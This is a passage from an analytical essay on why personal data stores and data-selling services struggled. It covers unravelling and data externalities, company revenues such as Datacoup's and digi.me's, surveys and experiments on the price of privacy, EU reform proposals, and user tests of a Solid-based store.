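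Path dependence means that an early accident can decide which of two workable systems a society adopts. Email began as an open system, whereas most of the later services that data stores were meant to replace began as commercial products under one company's control. In the threshold model, one store thrives and an identical one stalls only because the first happens to start with more services and users. But this explanation fits almost any failure. It would be more convincing if data stores had missed only one good opportunity, but they had many over two decades, some with very large sponsors.

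### Unravelling

Even a store that got past the cold start might not remain the intermediary between people and organisations. In *Unraveling Privacy*, the law professor Scott Peppet (2011) describes how people can end up having to hand over their data because they control it. He imagines a "personal prospectus", a digital record that employers, hospitals and banks have verified and that its owner can show to anyone. He names a company called Personal as having a very similar idea.

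Suppose an insurer covers five drivers whose expected yearly claims are $200, $400, $600, $800 and $1,000. If it can't tell them apart, it charges each of them $600. The two safest drivers then show it their driving records to get a lower price. The other three cost $800 on average, so the insurer raises their premium to $800, and the $600 driver now gains by disclosing too. The premium for the remaining two rises to $900, which leads the $800 driver to disclose. The last driver pays $1,000 whether he shows his record or not. Although every disclosure was voluntary, each round raised the premium for the drivers who kept their records private.

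Unravelling happens only if disclosure is cheap and easy to verify, and the other party treats silence as bad news. Before American law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressing used them consistently, but makers of fattier dressings did not. Shoppers couldn't tell the worst unlabelled dressings from the moderately bad ones. Social norms can also slow unravelling. When colleges made admission test scores optional, some women and African American applicants withheld respectable scores, perhaps because they thought the test was unfair. Peppet doubts that these obstacles would help much against an insurer, which knows exactly what to look for, and argues that privacy advocates need to consider limits on how organisations use information.

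Unravelling is a better argument against relying on data stores for privacy than an explanation of why so few people used them. A discount for safe drivers is a reason to open a store, so unravelling should have brought in users. But it could also lead people to skip the store and share data directly with companies. The insurer Progressive, for example, offered discounts of up to 25% to drivers who let it put its own monitor in their cars.

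Businesses can leave an intermediary as well. *Referral Infomediaries* (Chen, Iyer and Padmanabhan, 2002) examines websites that collect price quotes for shoppers from enrolled retailers. A retailer can use such a site to offer lower prices online than it charges other customers. If the site reaches too many shoppers, no retailer gains by belonging to it, presumably because too few customers are left to pay the higher price. An earlier version of the paper, *Referral Infomediaries and Retail Competition* (2001), found that the site can avoid this if it can identify different kinds of shopper. That remedy is awkward for an infomediary that promises privacy. But the problem arises only after a site has become very popular, and Lumeria and its rivals were not.

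### Data externalities

A company can learn a lot about someone from data about similar people. Economists call this a data externality because one person's decision to share data affects others who had no say in it.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, work out what this does to prices. In their simplest case, a platform offers to buy data from two people, and each accepts any price that covers the privacy she loses by selling. Let *v* be what a person would lose if the platform knew her perfectly, and let ρ be the correlation between the two people's characteristics. If both sell, each receives:

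```
v × (2 − ρ²)² / (2 × (4 − ρ²))
```

Suppose *v* is $1. If the two people have nothing in common (ρ = 0), each person receives 50 cents. If they are exactly alike (ρ = 1), each person receives about 17 cents, because the other person's data already reveals most of what the platform could learn about her. The platform then pays about 33 cents for both people's data, less than the 50 cents it would pay for one person's alone.

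A low price for personal data is poor evidence that people care little about privacy. When two users are nearly identical, both will sell their data even if each values her privacy at more than three times what the information is worth to the platform. The market works well only if people with strong privacy concerns have little in common with anyone else. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

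Acemoglu and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles an infomediary. A mediator would collect everyone's data, including data from people who had refused to share it with the platform, and transform it so that the platform learned nothing about those people. Everyone would have to trust the mediator. The economists acknowledge that this is an important practical constraint but don't solve it.

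*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models how the price of personal data changes as more consumers take part. In the model, an intermediary buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. The intermediary pays each consumer only for what her data adds to everyone else's. If all the data together explains 60% of the variation in demand, and the data without hers explains 59.99%, her payment depends on the difference of 0.01 percentage points. As the number of consumers grows, each one's payment falls towards zero and the total paid to consumers stays below a fixed ceiling, while the intermediary's profit keeps growing.

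This result applies to anonymous data. If the data identifies each person, some of it concerns tastes that only she has, so her payment stays above zero however many others join. For example, the diets of Joan's neighbours reveal little about her hazelnut allergy. In the main version of the model, however, the intermediary earns more by collecting anonymous data.

Sharing data can also benefit other people. Patients with different needs may have the same mistaken idea of a treatment's risks, and pooling their data can help them correct it. Bergemann and colleagues show that an intermediary may be unable to profit from this, even though the patients would gain.

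Data externalities weaken two of the main reasons to join a data store. If thousands of similar customers sell their data, a customer earns little by selling hers and protects little of her privacy by refusing, because their data already reveals much about her. She still benefits from having her own records in one place. The theory therefore predicts trouble for stores that offer payment or privacy, but not for a service like Kaiser's online health record.

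### Would a popular store have protected privacy?

A data store could attract millions of users and still do little for their privacy. Narayanan and colleagues ask what a user would need for complete control. If she rents a server from Amazon, the company will hand over her data when a court orders it. If she keeps the data at home, she needs a reliable connection, backups and some skill in security. Independent experts would have to inspect the software and every update to it, which would make automatic updates difficult. The hardware might contain a back door, and the problem of copied data would remain.

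"A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures" concludes that absolute control is impossible and that control is probably the wrong way to think about privacy. Its co-author Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, holds that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its setting. For example, anyone can read a public Facebook post, but Facebook had defences to keep such posts out of search engines' stored copies, so the person who wrote one could still meaningfully delete it. That is harder to ensure on a decentralised network.

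Defenders of data stores can answer that people don't need perfect control to be better off. Janssen and colleagues report that supporters expect stores to keep apps from reading each other's data, tell users more before they consent, and encourage developers to respect privacy. Contracts can add some protection. Mydex's terms, for instance, forbid app developers to pass data to third parties unless their notice to users expressly allows it. But companies that run data stores generally avoid having access to users' data, so they can't easily catch developers who break the rules. They may also lose income if they expel a developer.

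Janssen and colleagues' main objection is that "decentralising processing does not necessarily imply decentralising power". Consent works only if people can judge what will happen to their data, but Joan might let an app build a profile of her without realising that its maker could use the profile to influence her. An organisation whose app runs on thousands of stores can also learn things about a whole population that no single user can see. Some promoters even tell businesses that stores will make people more willing to share data.

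One answer is to let civil society groups write default settings that users can adopt, so that fewer people have to work out the risks themselves. That would make consent easier but do little about the imbalance of power. Janssen and colleagues argue convincingly that data stores cannot change the business models that create the demand for personal data. They are less convincing on whether a store leaves its users worse off, because that depends on how much more data people would share, and they have no figures on this.

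Neither critique explains low uptake unless people stayed away because they noticed these weaknesses. Narayanan and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that people rarely choose a product for its privacy alone.

### Why other intermediaries survive

Narayanan and colleagues left open why infomediaries did not last. Employment agents and appraisers have lasted, even though they also stand between two parties who could deal with each other directly.

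An employment agency also has a cold start, but a much easier one. An employer with a single vacancy needs only one suitable candidate, and a good hire is worth far more than 50 cents. If each user in the threshold model were worth $500 to a service, the service would join once there were more than 100 users instead of 100,000. An agency can reach that size in one town or trade.

The other difference is that a buyer of personal data has a cheap alternative to getting it from the person. A shop already has its own record of what Joan bought and can guess much of the rest from data about similar customers. An employer can't get a plumber's work done by studying other plumbers. Data externalities therefore help explain why organisations could do without an infomediary but not without an agent.

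Some intermediaries in personal data have done well. Bergemann and colleagues note that the market research company Nielsen rewards people for access to their browsing and purchasing data and sells the results as totals for local markets. Nielsen can work with a panel of households rather than most of the population, and its clients don't need to know who the panelists are.

Copying is the only one of these problems that affects every data store that lets others read its data, and it limits the privacy a store can offer more than it limits how many people join. The other arguments predict failure under particular conditions. Narayanan and colleagues advised designers to check whether anyone has an economic incentive to fill each role in the system, and suspected that a lack of such incentives was the most common reason for past failures.

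By that test, a mortgage application is more promising than a furniture purchase. The lender needs Joan's own salary and debts, cannot reliably infer them from data about her neighbours, and may earn enough from one loan to justify the cost of connecting to her store. Bolychevsky and Worthington also expected demand to come from organisations that need to verify facts such as a person's age, address or solvency. But unravelling would be hardest to resist in these cases, because a lender would have good reason to be suspicious of an applicant who refused to open her records.

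## What the data was worth and who would pay

A mortgage lender might pay well for one applicant's verified records, but most data stores planned for much smaller sums. Bolychevsky and Worthington collected the terms that several stores published in 2018. The Hub of All Things charged its users. Mydex and digi.me were free for users and charged the organisations or apps that wanted their data. Datacoup, a New York company that started in 2012, paid its users and hoped to recover the money by selling the data they shared. Some projects also relied on grants.

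| Who pays | Example | Terms | With 100,000 users, in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Hub of All Things | £4.99 a month or £50 a year | £5 million |
| Organisations | Mydex | £10,000 to set up and 15p per person connected, plus 25% after the first year | £25,000 from one client |
| Apps | digi.me | $0.10 per data transfer, up to $3 per user, app and year; or 7.5% of the app's fees if that is less | At most $600,000 |
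| Data buyers, with a share for users | Datacoup | Users receive up to $10 a month | Up to $12 million owed to users |
| Public funders | Hub of All Things, 2013 | £1.2 million grant | No link to user numbers |

The last column assumes that every Hub user pays, that one organisation connects all of Mydex's users in its first year, that each digi.me user has two apps, and that every Datacoup user earns the maximum.

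### Charging users or organisations

Users who pay bring in far more per head than the other sources of income. At £50 a year, the Hub needed fewer than 10,000 subscribers to match the most digi.me could earn from 100,000 people. But the Hub's rivals charged people nothing. Only five of the 13 stores surveyed in DataEthics' *Users Can Take Back Their Data in A PDS* (2021) took any money from users. Two of those relied entirely on user payments, and one of the two, Schluss, did not yet have a working app.

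Mydex's terms suited large clients. An organisation connecting 1,000 people would pay £10,150 in the first year, or about £10 a person, while one connecting 100,000 would pay 25p a person. This made small trials expensive, and cautious organisations usually want to start with one. Mydex told DataEthics that it served more than a million people through its partners. At 15p each, a million people would bring in £150,000, which is consistent with Mydex's small size.

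digi.me had 100,000 users in February 2019, according to Foroudi (2019), in *The quest to reclaim our data*. They had shared data with apps, so this is apparently a narrower group than the more than 400,000 users it had in 2016. If each of them used two apps and both apps paid the maximum, digi.me would earn:

```
100,000 users × 2 apps × $3 = $600,000 a year
```

The real figure was probably much lower. An app paid the $3 maximum for a user only if it transferred that user's data 30 times a year and charged them at least $40. Below $40, the 7.5% share was cheaper. Start-ups that had raised less than $10 million or had revenue below $1 million could use the service for free. Foroudi describes the apps as "quite niche", so many of them may have paid digi.me nothing. Her examples include one that checks for a diabetic eye disease and a dating app that matches people by their spending.

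According to DataEthics, digi.me had raised more than $30 million by 2021. At $600,000 a year, it would have needed more than 50 years to earn that back, even with no running costs. The prices could have supported a company with many millions of users, but digi.me had to spend investors' money until it had that many.

Charging organisations also affects whom a store tries to please. Seven of the 13 stores in the survey sold data products, and digi.me had no other income. DataEthics argues that such stores will be under pressure to favour their paying customers, and that a cooperative, where each member has one vote, can resist this pressure better than an ordinary company. Its authors had ties to two of the stores, one of them a cooperative, and the survey relied on what the stores wrote about themselves. Still, the argument fits what Goldman had seen among his own clients years earlier.

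Grants avoid this pull, but they usually pay for building a system, not for running it. The European Union helped start its common data spaces, which are shared systems for exchanging data within a sector such as health or energy. *Europeans should be allowed to trade personal data* (Heidhues, Jacobson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies involved are now struggling to find a business model and that few of the spaces are fully operational. A government can also run a service itself. Brazil's state-owned company Dataprev has launched dWallet, which is meant to help people earn money from their data.

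### Datacoup and its successors

In a 2014 trial, Datacoup offered $8 a month to people who connected their social media accounts and card transactions. The Register's *Your personal data is worth a measly eight bucks a month* reported that Datacoup had 1,500 testers but no customer for their data. At its public launch, the company raised the maximum to $10 a month and had a waiting list of more than 10,000 people. It still had no buyers and was paying users with its own money, according to Money's *Forget Facebook, Meet The Company That Will Pay You*. If everyone on the list had joined and earned the maximum, Datacoup would have owed them more than $1.2 million a year.

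Datacoup's co-founder, Matt Hogan, said several companies were interested in working with it if the platform succeeded. This was a cold-start problem made more expensive because Datacoup had to pay its users for as long as the companies waited.

The Casualty Actuarial Society's *A Personal data Marketplace* (2015) is a set of slides in which Datacoup presented its plans to the insurance industry. Hedge funds, retailers and marketers could buy findings about groups, such as the monthly card spending of 5,000 women in their late twenties. Banks and insurers could deal with named people. A bank might reduce the fees on a customer's account if she shared her health, search and social media data. Datacoup also promised more accurate pricing, the use of data that leads to unravelling. One slide included the data broker Acxiom's boast that it had 1,500 pieces of information on each American adult,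 so an insurer could buy plenty of data about people without paying them.

By May 2020 Datacoup's website no longer processed sign-ups, and its social media accounts had been inactive for more than a year, according to motoring.co.za's *Money for scrolling on phone?* (2020). The company seems to have wound down before then.

An earlier venture, Root Vault, did find buyers. It grew out of a project that the entrepreneur Seth Goldstein began in 2005, and it recorded people's browsing so that they could sell the data. Its main customers were mortgage brokers looking for borrowers. But it never had enough users, and the housing crisis then ruined the brokers. Goldstein told *Money* that selling one's own data was still too much trouble for such a modest reward.

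New companies kept appearing. Customer Experience Matrix's *Eager to Sell Your Personal Data?* (2018) reviewed a group of them that had been encouraged partly by the hope that blockchains would make tiny payments cheap, and warned readers that they would have to wait to sell their data. CitizenMe's users earned about £5 a month on average in 2019. In 2020 Killi offered up to $10 a month, and the founder of UBDI said its most active users made about $40.

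Revenue figures are a useful check on what companies claim their users earn. *Monetizing Your Personal Data*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a BigToken executive's claim that the company's users averaged about $15 a week, or $780 a year. The same article puts annual revenue below $10 million for each of the largest companies that pay consumers. Even if one of these companies paid out all its revenue, it could pay fewer than 13,000 people at BigToken's rate.

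Neil Sweeney, who headed Killi, now runs Reklaim, a listed company that has found paying customers. Reklaim (2026) reported revenue of C$4.99 million for 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of C$3.16 million, nearly three times that of a year earlier, and its third quarterly profit in a row, according to Quartr's *Reklaim Q3 2026 earnings summary*. Some of the revenue may come from its other services, such as removing people's data from brokers' files. But Reklaim is good evidence that a small company in this field can survive on what organisations will pay.

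Reklaim is weaker evidence that users can earn much. Its gross profit for the quarter was C$2.75 million, after C$0.41 million in direct costs of sales. If those costs include payments to users, the payments were at most 13% of revenue. Killi had about a million users in 2020, and if Reklaim has as many today, its total revenue for 2025 was about C$5 per user.

### Why one person's data sells for little

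Heidhues and colleagues give the example of a woman who has just searched for flights to Lisbon and a Portuguese hotel that would like to show her an ad. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hotel will pay €20 to reach each person planning such a trip, and that 1,000 people in a million are planning one this week. A platform with access to all million people's searches can find those 1,000 and charge the hotel €20,000, or 2 cents for each person whose searches it had to look through. The platform can then do the same for thousands of other advertisers.

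Suppose Joan tries to sell the hotel her own search history. There is one chance in a thousand that she is planning a trip to Lisbon, and the hotel has to deal with her separately to find out. If she is, her data is valuable for only a few days. Communications of the ACM makes a similar comparison between someone who plans to buy a Tesla within a month and someone looking for a cheap used minivan.

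The platform also owns the page where the ad appears. KQED's *Why Privacy Advocates Are Worried About Newsom's Call for a Digital Dividend* explains that data becomes valuable when a company has it on millions of people and controls how advertisers reach them. Datacoup had data on a few thousand people and no place to show them ads. Much of Google's or Facebook's revenue per user comes from selling access to an audience, so it is a poor guide to what a user could earn by selling the same data elsewhere.

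Data externalities push the price down further. An executive at Invisibly, another company that pays for data, told Communications of the ACM that one person's "marginal contribution" was surprisingly low. Oded Netzer, a business professor at Columbia University, wondered in Money whether companies needed more data at all. The people who sign up may also be less valuable to data buyers. The Register suggested that anyone who would give up this much data for $8 a month was unlikely to be a big spender.

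Selling personal data doesn't make it scarce. In IAPP's *Start-up offers cash to track users*, the economist Alessandro Acquisti pointed out that the social networks and banks still had the data people sold through Datacoup. *Inside the Insight Economy* (Verborgh, 2025) argues that goods anyone can copy are in infinite supply and cannot form a proper market, and proposes trading insights drawn from the data instead. Trading insights would reduce the copying problem, but a buyer can pass on an insight too.

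### What people say they would accept

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, surveyed 2,082 residents aged 15 and over in December 2024. Its *Monetisation of personal data* (2025) reports that 65% would sell their data and 35% would not at any price. Among those willing to sell, 28% (about 18% of everyone surveyed) chose 10 to 30 euros a month, the most common price, and 14% wanted more than 200 euros.

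digi.me's maximum of $600,000 comes to 50 cents a month for each of its 100,000 users. digi.me did not pay for data, but this is the most it could have given them if it had passed on every dollar. The most common price in the survey is roughly 20 to 60 times as much. Only 4% of the respondents would sell for one euro a month.

The CNIL is more optimistic about what companies could pay. It compared its survey with a study of how much advertisers on Meta gain from data about people's activity elsewhere, and arrived at a market price of around 40 euros a month for each service. This seems much more than most people could earn. Heidhues and colleagues estimate that Google and Meta together made 30 to 45 billion euros of profit in Europe in 2024. Even if the two companies gave all of it to the EU's roughly 450 million people, each person would get only about 6 to 8 euros a month.

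The CNIL itself expects the real price to be below 40 euros and thinks some people who refused would accept an actual offer. Nobody in the survey sold any data, so respondents lost no money by asking for 200 euros or by refusing to sell. Their answers are better evidence that many people dislike the idea of selling their data than of the price they would accept.

In *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025) tried to get more honest prices by running two online experiments with 2,500 American users of the social network X. In the first, some participants considered an offer from a single researcher and others considered a marketplace with many buyers. Participants named the lowest price they would accept for a copy of their X data, and the computer drew a price at random. The sale would go ahead only if the participant's price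 was no higher than the computer's, so anyone who asked for more than their true minimum risked losing a sale they wanted. In the marketplace, at least 25 buyers also had to accept the participant's price.

About two thirds of the participants in the first experiment were willing to sell their data. The marketplace raised that share by 6.8 percentage points compared with a single offer. About 64% of marketplace participants set a price within their suggested range, which was either $0.25 to $1 or $1 to $1.75. Earlier studies had usually offered $5 to $10 for such data. Because data can be copied, a seller in a marketplace could sell the same data to 25 buyers at $1 each and earn $25.

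But these buyers were imaginary. Alizadeh and Gilardi told participants at the end that they would not collect any data, so the experiment measured willingness to sell, not whether 25 organisations would want to buy. Datacoup also had people willing to sell. The suggested range may also have lowered prices, as participants had little else to go on. The French respondents were pricing their data in general, by the month, while the Americans were pricing a single copy from one network, so the two sets of prices are not directly comparable. Even so, such a large gap suggests that people have no settled price and work one out from the question.

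### The case for changing the law

Heidhues and colleagues think nobody knows what personal data would sell for, because a proper market has never existed. They blame large platforms, which collect data without giving people a real choice, and European law, which makes it hard to offer people anything in return. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, wrote in 2019 that personal data cannot be "considered as a tradeable commodity". The Data Governance Act, in force since 2023, bars data intermediaries from profiting from trade in the data. Heidhues and colleagues also read the GDPR as preventing people from delegating their privacy choices, which leaves an intermediary with less to do.

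They propose that a large platform offer the same service in three versions:

- **Free:** The platform collects little data and shows ads that rely on little targeting.
- **Subsidised:** The user receives money or another benefit and agrees to tracking across the web.
- **Paid:** The user pays a fee, and the platform collects no data and shows no ads.

Users get their bargaining power from a free version without tracking, because the platform then has to offer them something to accept tracking. Regulators would check that the platform presented the choice fairly, and would forbid trade in sensitive data.

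Critics object that poor people would feel the most pressure to sell. Carolyn Tackett of Access Now, a digital rights group, made this argument about the apps that paid users in 2020. Heidhues and colleagues respond by comparing the sale of data to employment. Workers give up some freedom of movement for a wage, and societies regulate safety and working hours instead of banning jobs. The CNIL warns that a general market would harm the minority who find any sale of personal data unacceptable. This objection is weaker against the three versions, because those people could choose the free one and sell nothing.

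European restrictions cannot explain the failure of AllAdvantage or Datacoup, which were American companies, and the Data Governance Act came too late to explain most of the European failures. The other half of the argument does apply to these failures, because advertisers had little reason to buy from a company like Datacoup when platforms and brokers could collect similar data without paying anyone. A default that stopped them from doing so would make a person's permission scarcer and probably raise its price, though the profit figures still limit how far it could rise.

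A market of this kind might not need personal data stores. Heidhues and colleagues consider their proposal most practical for companies as large as Google and Meta, which could pay their users directly. A small website that someone visits once could not handle such payments by itself. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package proposed in November 2025, would relax some of the restrictions on intermediaries that might handle them instead. Heidhues and colleagues also suggest that AI agents could apply a consumer's instructions each time a site asked for data, although they admit that building such a system is "far from easy".

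## Experiments and user studies on privacy choices and ease of use

The CNIL's survey respondents had no money at stake, but other researchers have watched people spend money or turn down a discount when one option was slightly more private than another. Designers have also tested whether people can understand and use a data store, since someone who cares about privacy may still find one too much work.

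### Paying a little more for privacy

Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010), in *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, offered 225 students in Berlin a DVD from either of two branches of an online shop. Both branches required a name, postal address and email address. The Frankfurt branch also required a date of birth and monthly income, while the Cologne branch instead required a year of birth and a favourite colour. Seventy-four students bought a DVD. When the Frankfurt branch was one euro cheaper, 39 of 42 buyers chose it.

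When the prices were equal, 15 buyers chose Frankfurt and 17 chose Cologne. This is harder to explain, because the Frankfurt buyers could have kept their income private at no cost. All 13 of them who gave a clear rating of the branch's privacy practices were dissatisfied. Of all participants, 95% said they were interested in protecting their personal information.

The buyers look less careless when their choices are compared with their own answers. After the purchase, the researchers asked how willing they were to reveal various details. At equal prices, 25 of the 32 buyers were less willing to reveal their income than their favourite colour, and 17 of those 25 had chosen Cologne. The seven who were no less willing to reveal their income had all chosen Frankfurt. Buyers concerned about revealing their income were therefore more likely to have made the more private choice, although some may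 have fitted their answers to what they had just done. But a small discount outweighed this concern for most buyers. When Frankfurt was a euro cheaper, 32 of the 35 who were less willing to reveal their income still bought there.

Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007) found in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* that some shoppers would pay more if they could easily see which shops were more private. The shoppers used Privacy Finder, a search engine that read shops' P3P policies and displayed up to four green boxes beside each result. More boxes meant a closer match with the shopper's privacy preferences. According to Innovations Report's *Online shoppers will pay extra to protect privacy*, 72 people took part. Each received $45 to buy a pack of batteries and a vibrator, which cost about $15 each, and could keep the change.

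*Are You Willing To Pay More For Privacy?* (Greenberg-Berger, 2007) reports that people who saw privacy ratings paid 59 cents more for batteries and 62 cents more for a vibrator than people who saw plain search results, a premium of about 4%. A third group saw irrelevant icons and paid almost the same as the group without icons, so the effect came from the privacy information and not from the presence of icons.

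Tsai and colleagues chose participants who worried about privacy, whereas Beresford and colleagues avoided drawing attention to the subject. The premium is therefore evidence about concerned shoppers who see a clear rating while choosing. A larger laboratory test in Berlin also found limited willingness to pay for privacy. Threatpost (2012) reports that the 443 participants, who were shopping for cinema tickets, were reluctant to pay more than 50 euro cents extra to keep details such as a phone number from marketers.

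The search engine Privacy Finder gave P3P users a more useful result than a blocked cookie. But according to Innovations Report, little more than 20% of shopping sites had a P3P policy, so Privacy Finder had nothing to display for most shops.

A paid data store needs people to keep paying, so a subscription is a closer comparison than a single purchase. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) describes a study of Gmail users by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler. On average, respondents rated the automated scanning of their email 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness. Only about 35% would pay for a service without scanning, and the median amount they would pay was $15 a year. The Hub of All Things charged £50 a year, more than three times as much.

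### Starting with privacy or without it

How much people seem to value privacy also depends on whether they think they already have it. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein tested this in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013) with 349 women shopping at a mall near Pittsburgh. For answering a short survey, each woman could have either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that would let the researchers link her name to what she bought with it.

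Some women received one of the cards and could then swap it for the other. Others simply chose between the two.

| How the researchers offered the cards | Share who ended up with the anonymous card |
|---|---|
| She received the anonymous card and could swap it | 52.1% |
| She chose freely, with the anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| She chose freely, with the identified card described first | 26.7% |
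| She received the identified card and could swap it | 9.7% |

Women who started with the anonymous card were five times as likely to end up with it as women who started with the other card. Swapping was easy, since both bins of cards were within arm's reach. Standard economic theory predicts no such difference, because all four groups had the same two options, whether a woman was selling her privacy for $2 or paying $2 to get it.

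Most people who consider a data store are like the women who started with the identified card, because companies already have their data. To get some privacy back by using a store, they must spend money or effort, and fewer than one in ten of those women paid $2 for privacy. If their data had been protected from the start, many of them might refuse to sell it. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that this can become a vicious circle, in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less and give away more data, which leaves them feeling they have even less.

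Still, 51 of the 143 women in the two groups that chose freely, or about 36%, gave up $2 for anonymity. In a fifth group, the anonymous card was worth $12 and the identified one $10, and almost everyone took the anonymous card. Acquisti and colleagues read this partly as a preference for anonymity, but someone who cared only about money would have made the same choice.

### Pizza and Bitcoin wallets

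In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2018) report three experiments they ran when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave its undergraduates Bitcoin in 2014. In the first, they asked about 3,100 students for their closest friends' email addresses and offered a random half of the students pizza in return. Among students not offered pizza, 5.3% protected their friends by entering only invalid addresses, compared with about 2.5% of those offered it.

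Athey and colleagues describe this as a fall of 54%. But the offer of pizza changed the behaviour of about three students in a hundred, because nearly 95% gave real addresses without it. The addresses belonged to the students' friends, so the experiment may show more about how students treat their friends' privacy than about how they treat their own.

In the second experiment, each student chose a digital wallet to hold the Bitcoin. Some wallets were better at hiding transactions from the public, and others at hiding them from the government or from the company acting as intermediary. The researchers listed the wallets in random order. When the wallet that best hid transactions from the public was listed first, 78% of students chose it, compared with 65% when it was listed lower. For the wallet that best hid transactions from the intermediary, the shares were 29% and 15%, and for the one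 that best hid them from the government, they were 12% and 8%.

Half of the students also saw an explanation of the trade-offs. This reduced the effect of the wallets' order from about 18 percentage points to 8, both for the wallet that best protected privacy from the public and for the one that best protected it from intermediaries. But it also made students much less likely to choose the wallet that protected them from intermediaries. When that wallet came first, 38% chose it without the explanation and 19% with it. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, concludes that more information did not stop people from going against their stated preferences.

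In the third experiment, some students read a reassuring text about encryption that was irrelevant to their choice. Among them, the share who took steps to escape government surveillance fell from 88% to 85%, a difference that was only weakly significant.

The wallet experiment is the most relevant to data stores. Having to read further down a list, which takes a few seconds, changed which kind of privacy many students got. Opening a data store, filling it and learning how to grant access takes far longer.

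### What small choices can reveal

Solove objects to drawing conclusions about the value of privacy from experiments like these. A student who tells a DVD shop his income has judged the risk of giving one fact to one shop. This doesn't contradict his saying in a survey that privacy matters to him, which is a general statement about a value. He also keeps some privacy, since he can still expect the shop not to publish his income. Solove argues that privacy is valuable partly because of what it does for society, and that this value can't be measured from individual transactions.

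This argument is a good reply to people who cite such experiments as a reason for weaker privacy laws. It is less useful for selling a data store, because a store also depends on the specific choices people make. A person can consistently support strict privacy laws, take the one-euro discount and never open a data store.

People who say they care about privacy often give their data away. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026), which reports an online field experiment, attributes this apparent contradiction to uncertainty about risk. People find it hard to know what will happen to their data, so giving it away does not mean they don't care. If Cofone is right, a store that promises protection from unspecified future harm will be hard to sell even to worried people. They can judge much more easily whether a store saves them ten minutes on a job application.

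The stakes in the experiments were also very small. The students in Berlin and Massachusetts were deciding about a euro, a pizza or a few email addresses, and the women in Pittsburgh about $2 and some future purchases. People might pay far more to protect medical records or bank statements. They might also be more afraid of putting those records in a personal data store, which the shopping experiments could not test.

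### Trying out a data store

*Understanding User Perceptions of Personal Data Stores* (Theys, Mechant and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Ghent University in Belgium, began with a survey of 2,335 adults in Flanders. Each person read a description of one or two uses for a data store and marked which kinds of data they would share for each use.

| Use | Data people were most willing to share | Data people were least willing to share |
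|---|---|---|
| Advice from a doctor | Medical history, 85% | Data from smart devices, 48% |
| Matching with jobs | Work experience, 72% | Personality test, 26% |
| Film and music recommendations | Viewing history, 38% | Social media connections, 10% |
| Overview of personal finances | Subscriptions, 30% | Investments, 18% |

People were more than twice as willing to share their medical history with a doctor as their viewing history with a media company, although most would probably call the medical history more sensitive. Theys and colleagues conclude that the recipient matters more than the type of data. Intention to use the personal data store was highest for health, about one point above finance or jobs on a seven-point scale. This intention fell by roughly 0.16 points for every ten years of age.

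The researchers then built a mock-up based on Solid and tested it with 17 people aged 18 to 44. The participants looked around a personal data store, added a diploma and connected a Spotify account. They shared data with a recruitment agency, a streaming service, a financial dashboard and a doctor, then reviewed the permissions they had given. They said what they were thinking as they went.

The 17 interviewees were more willing to share data than survey respondents of similar age. Among the interviewees, 94% would share their viewing history and 77% their personality tests, compared with 53% and 36% of the survey respondents. Theys and colleagues, who call the comparison exploratory, suggest that trying the store may have made its benefits clearer. But more than half of the interviewees had a master's degree or other postgraduate education, compared with less than a quarter of the survey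 group. Some may also have said yes to be polite, because the interviewer had worked on the product or at least seemed to represent it.

The test is weak evidence that people can operate a real store. Theys and colleagues collected reactions, not completion or error rates. Participants followed a fixed path through screens that contained no live data, so they could not get lost for long or connect the wrong account. The store was also filled in advance, which spared them the often difficult job of getting data out of the companies that held it.

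### What people misunderstood and whom they trusted

Participants found the basic controls easy to use but had trouble understanding why a service wanted certain data. Many could not see how their music or home city would help a streaming service recommend films. Some became more willing to share after they saw the recommendations. This is a problem for data stores, which normally need permission before they can show any results.

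Earlier tests found similar confusion. Theys and colleagues summarise one in which ten people used a working Solid demonstration to send a diploma to a recruitment agency. They liked having less paperwork but struggled to understand what a data store was. In another, 23 people discussed a BBC prototype that used data from services such as Spotify and Instagram to recommend programmes. They valued the control it gave them but found it hard to follow where the data went. The 2025 mock-up therefore avoided the term "personal data store" and focused on what people could do with their data.

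The participants worried most about security. Keeping everything in one place was convenient, but one participant pointed out that a thief with a single password could get "really everything", from medical records to bank details. Splitting the data into separate stores for health, money and entertainment would limit the damage from a break-in but would be less convenient.

Most participants wanted a government body to run the store or at least be connected to it. One would share data with the Flemish public broadcaster but not with a private competitor. This preference counts against the start-ups that built many of the stores, since few people had heard of these companies. Trust in public bodies varies between countries, however, and Theys and colleagues warn that the Flemish result may not apply elsewhere. Another participant, whose parents had both had cancer, feared that insurers would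 use the collected information against the family. This worry resembles Peppet's argument about unravelling, and better encryption would not remove it.

### The work of giving permission

In the mock-up, the opening requests from the four services covered 19 kinds of data: four for the recruitment agency, six for the streaming service, four for the financial dashboard and five for the doctor. At that rate, a person who used 50 services would have to consider nearly 240 items, and reconsider some of them whenever a service changed its request.

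Solove argues that managing privacy in this way "does not scale", because people can't learn enough about how thousands of organisations will combine and analyse their data over the years. Even a perfectly rational person would manage it badly. He considers resignation a reasonable response and thinks the law should regulate how organisations use data instead of giving individuals more tasks. His argument applies to data stores as much as to privacy settings, because finer control usually requires more decisions.

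The mock-up included automatic rules meant to reduce this burden, such as one that refused all requests for data for personalised advertising. Most participants found these advanced settings overwhelming, and only a few wanted them. Rules save work later but require people to think through situations that have not come up yet.

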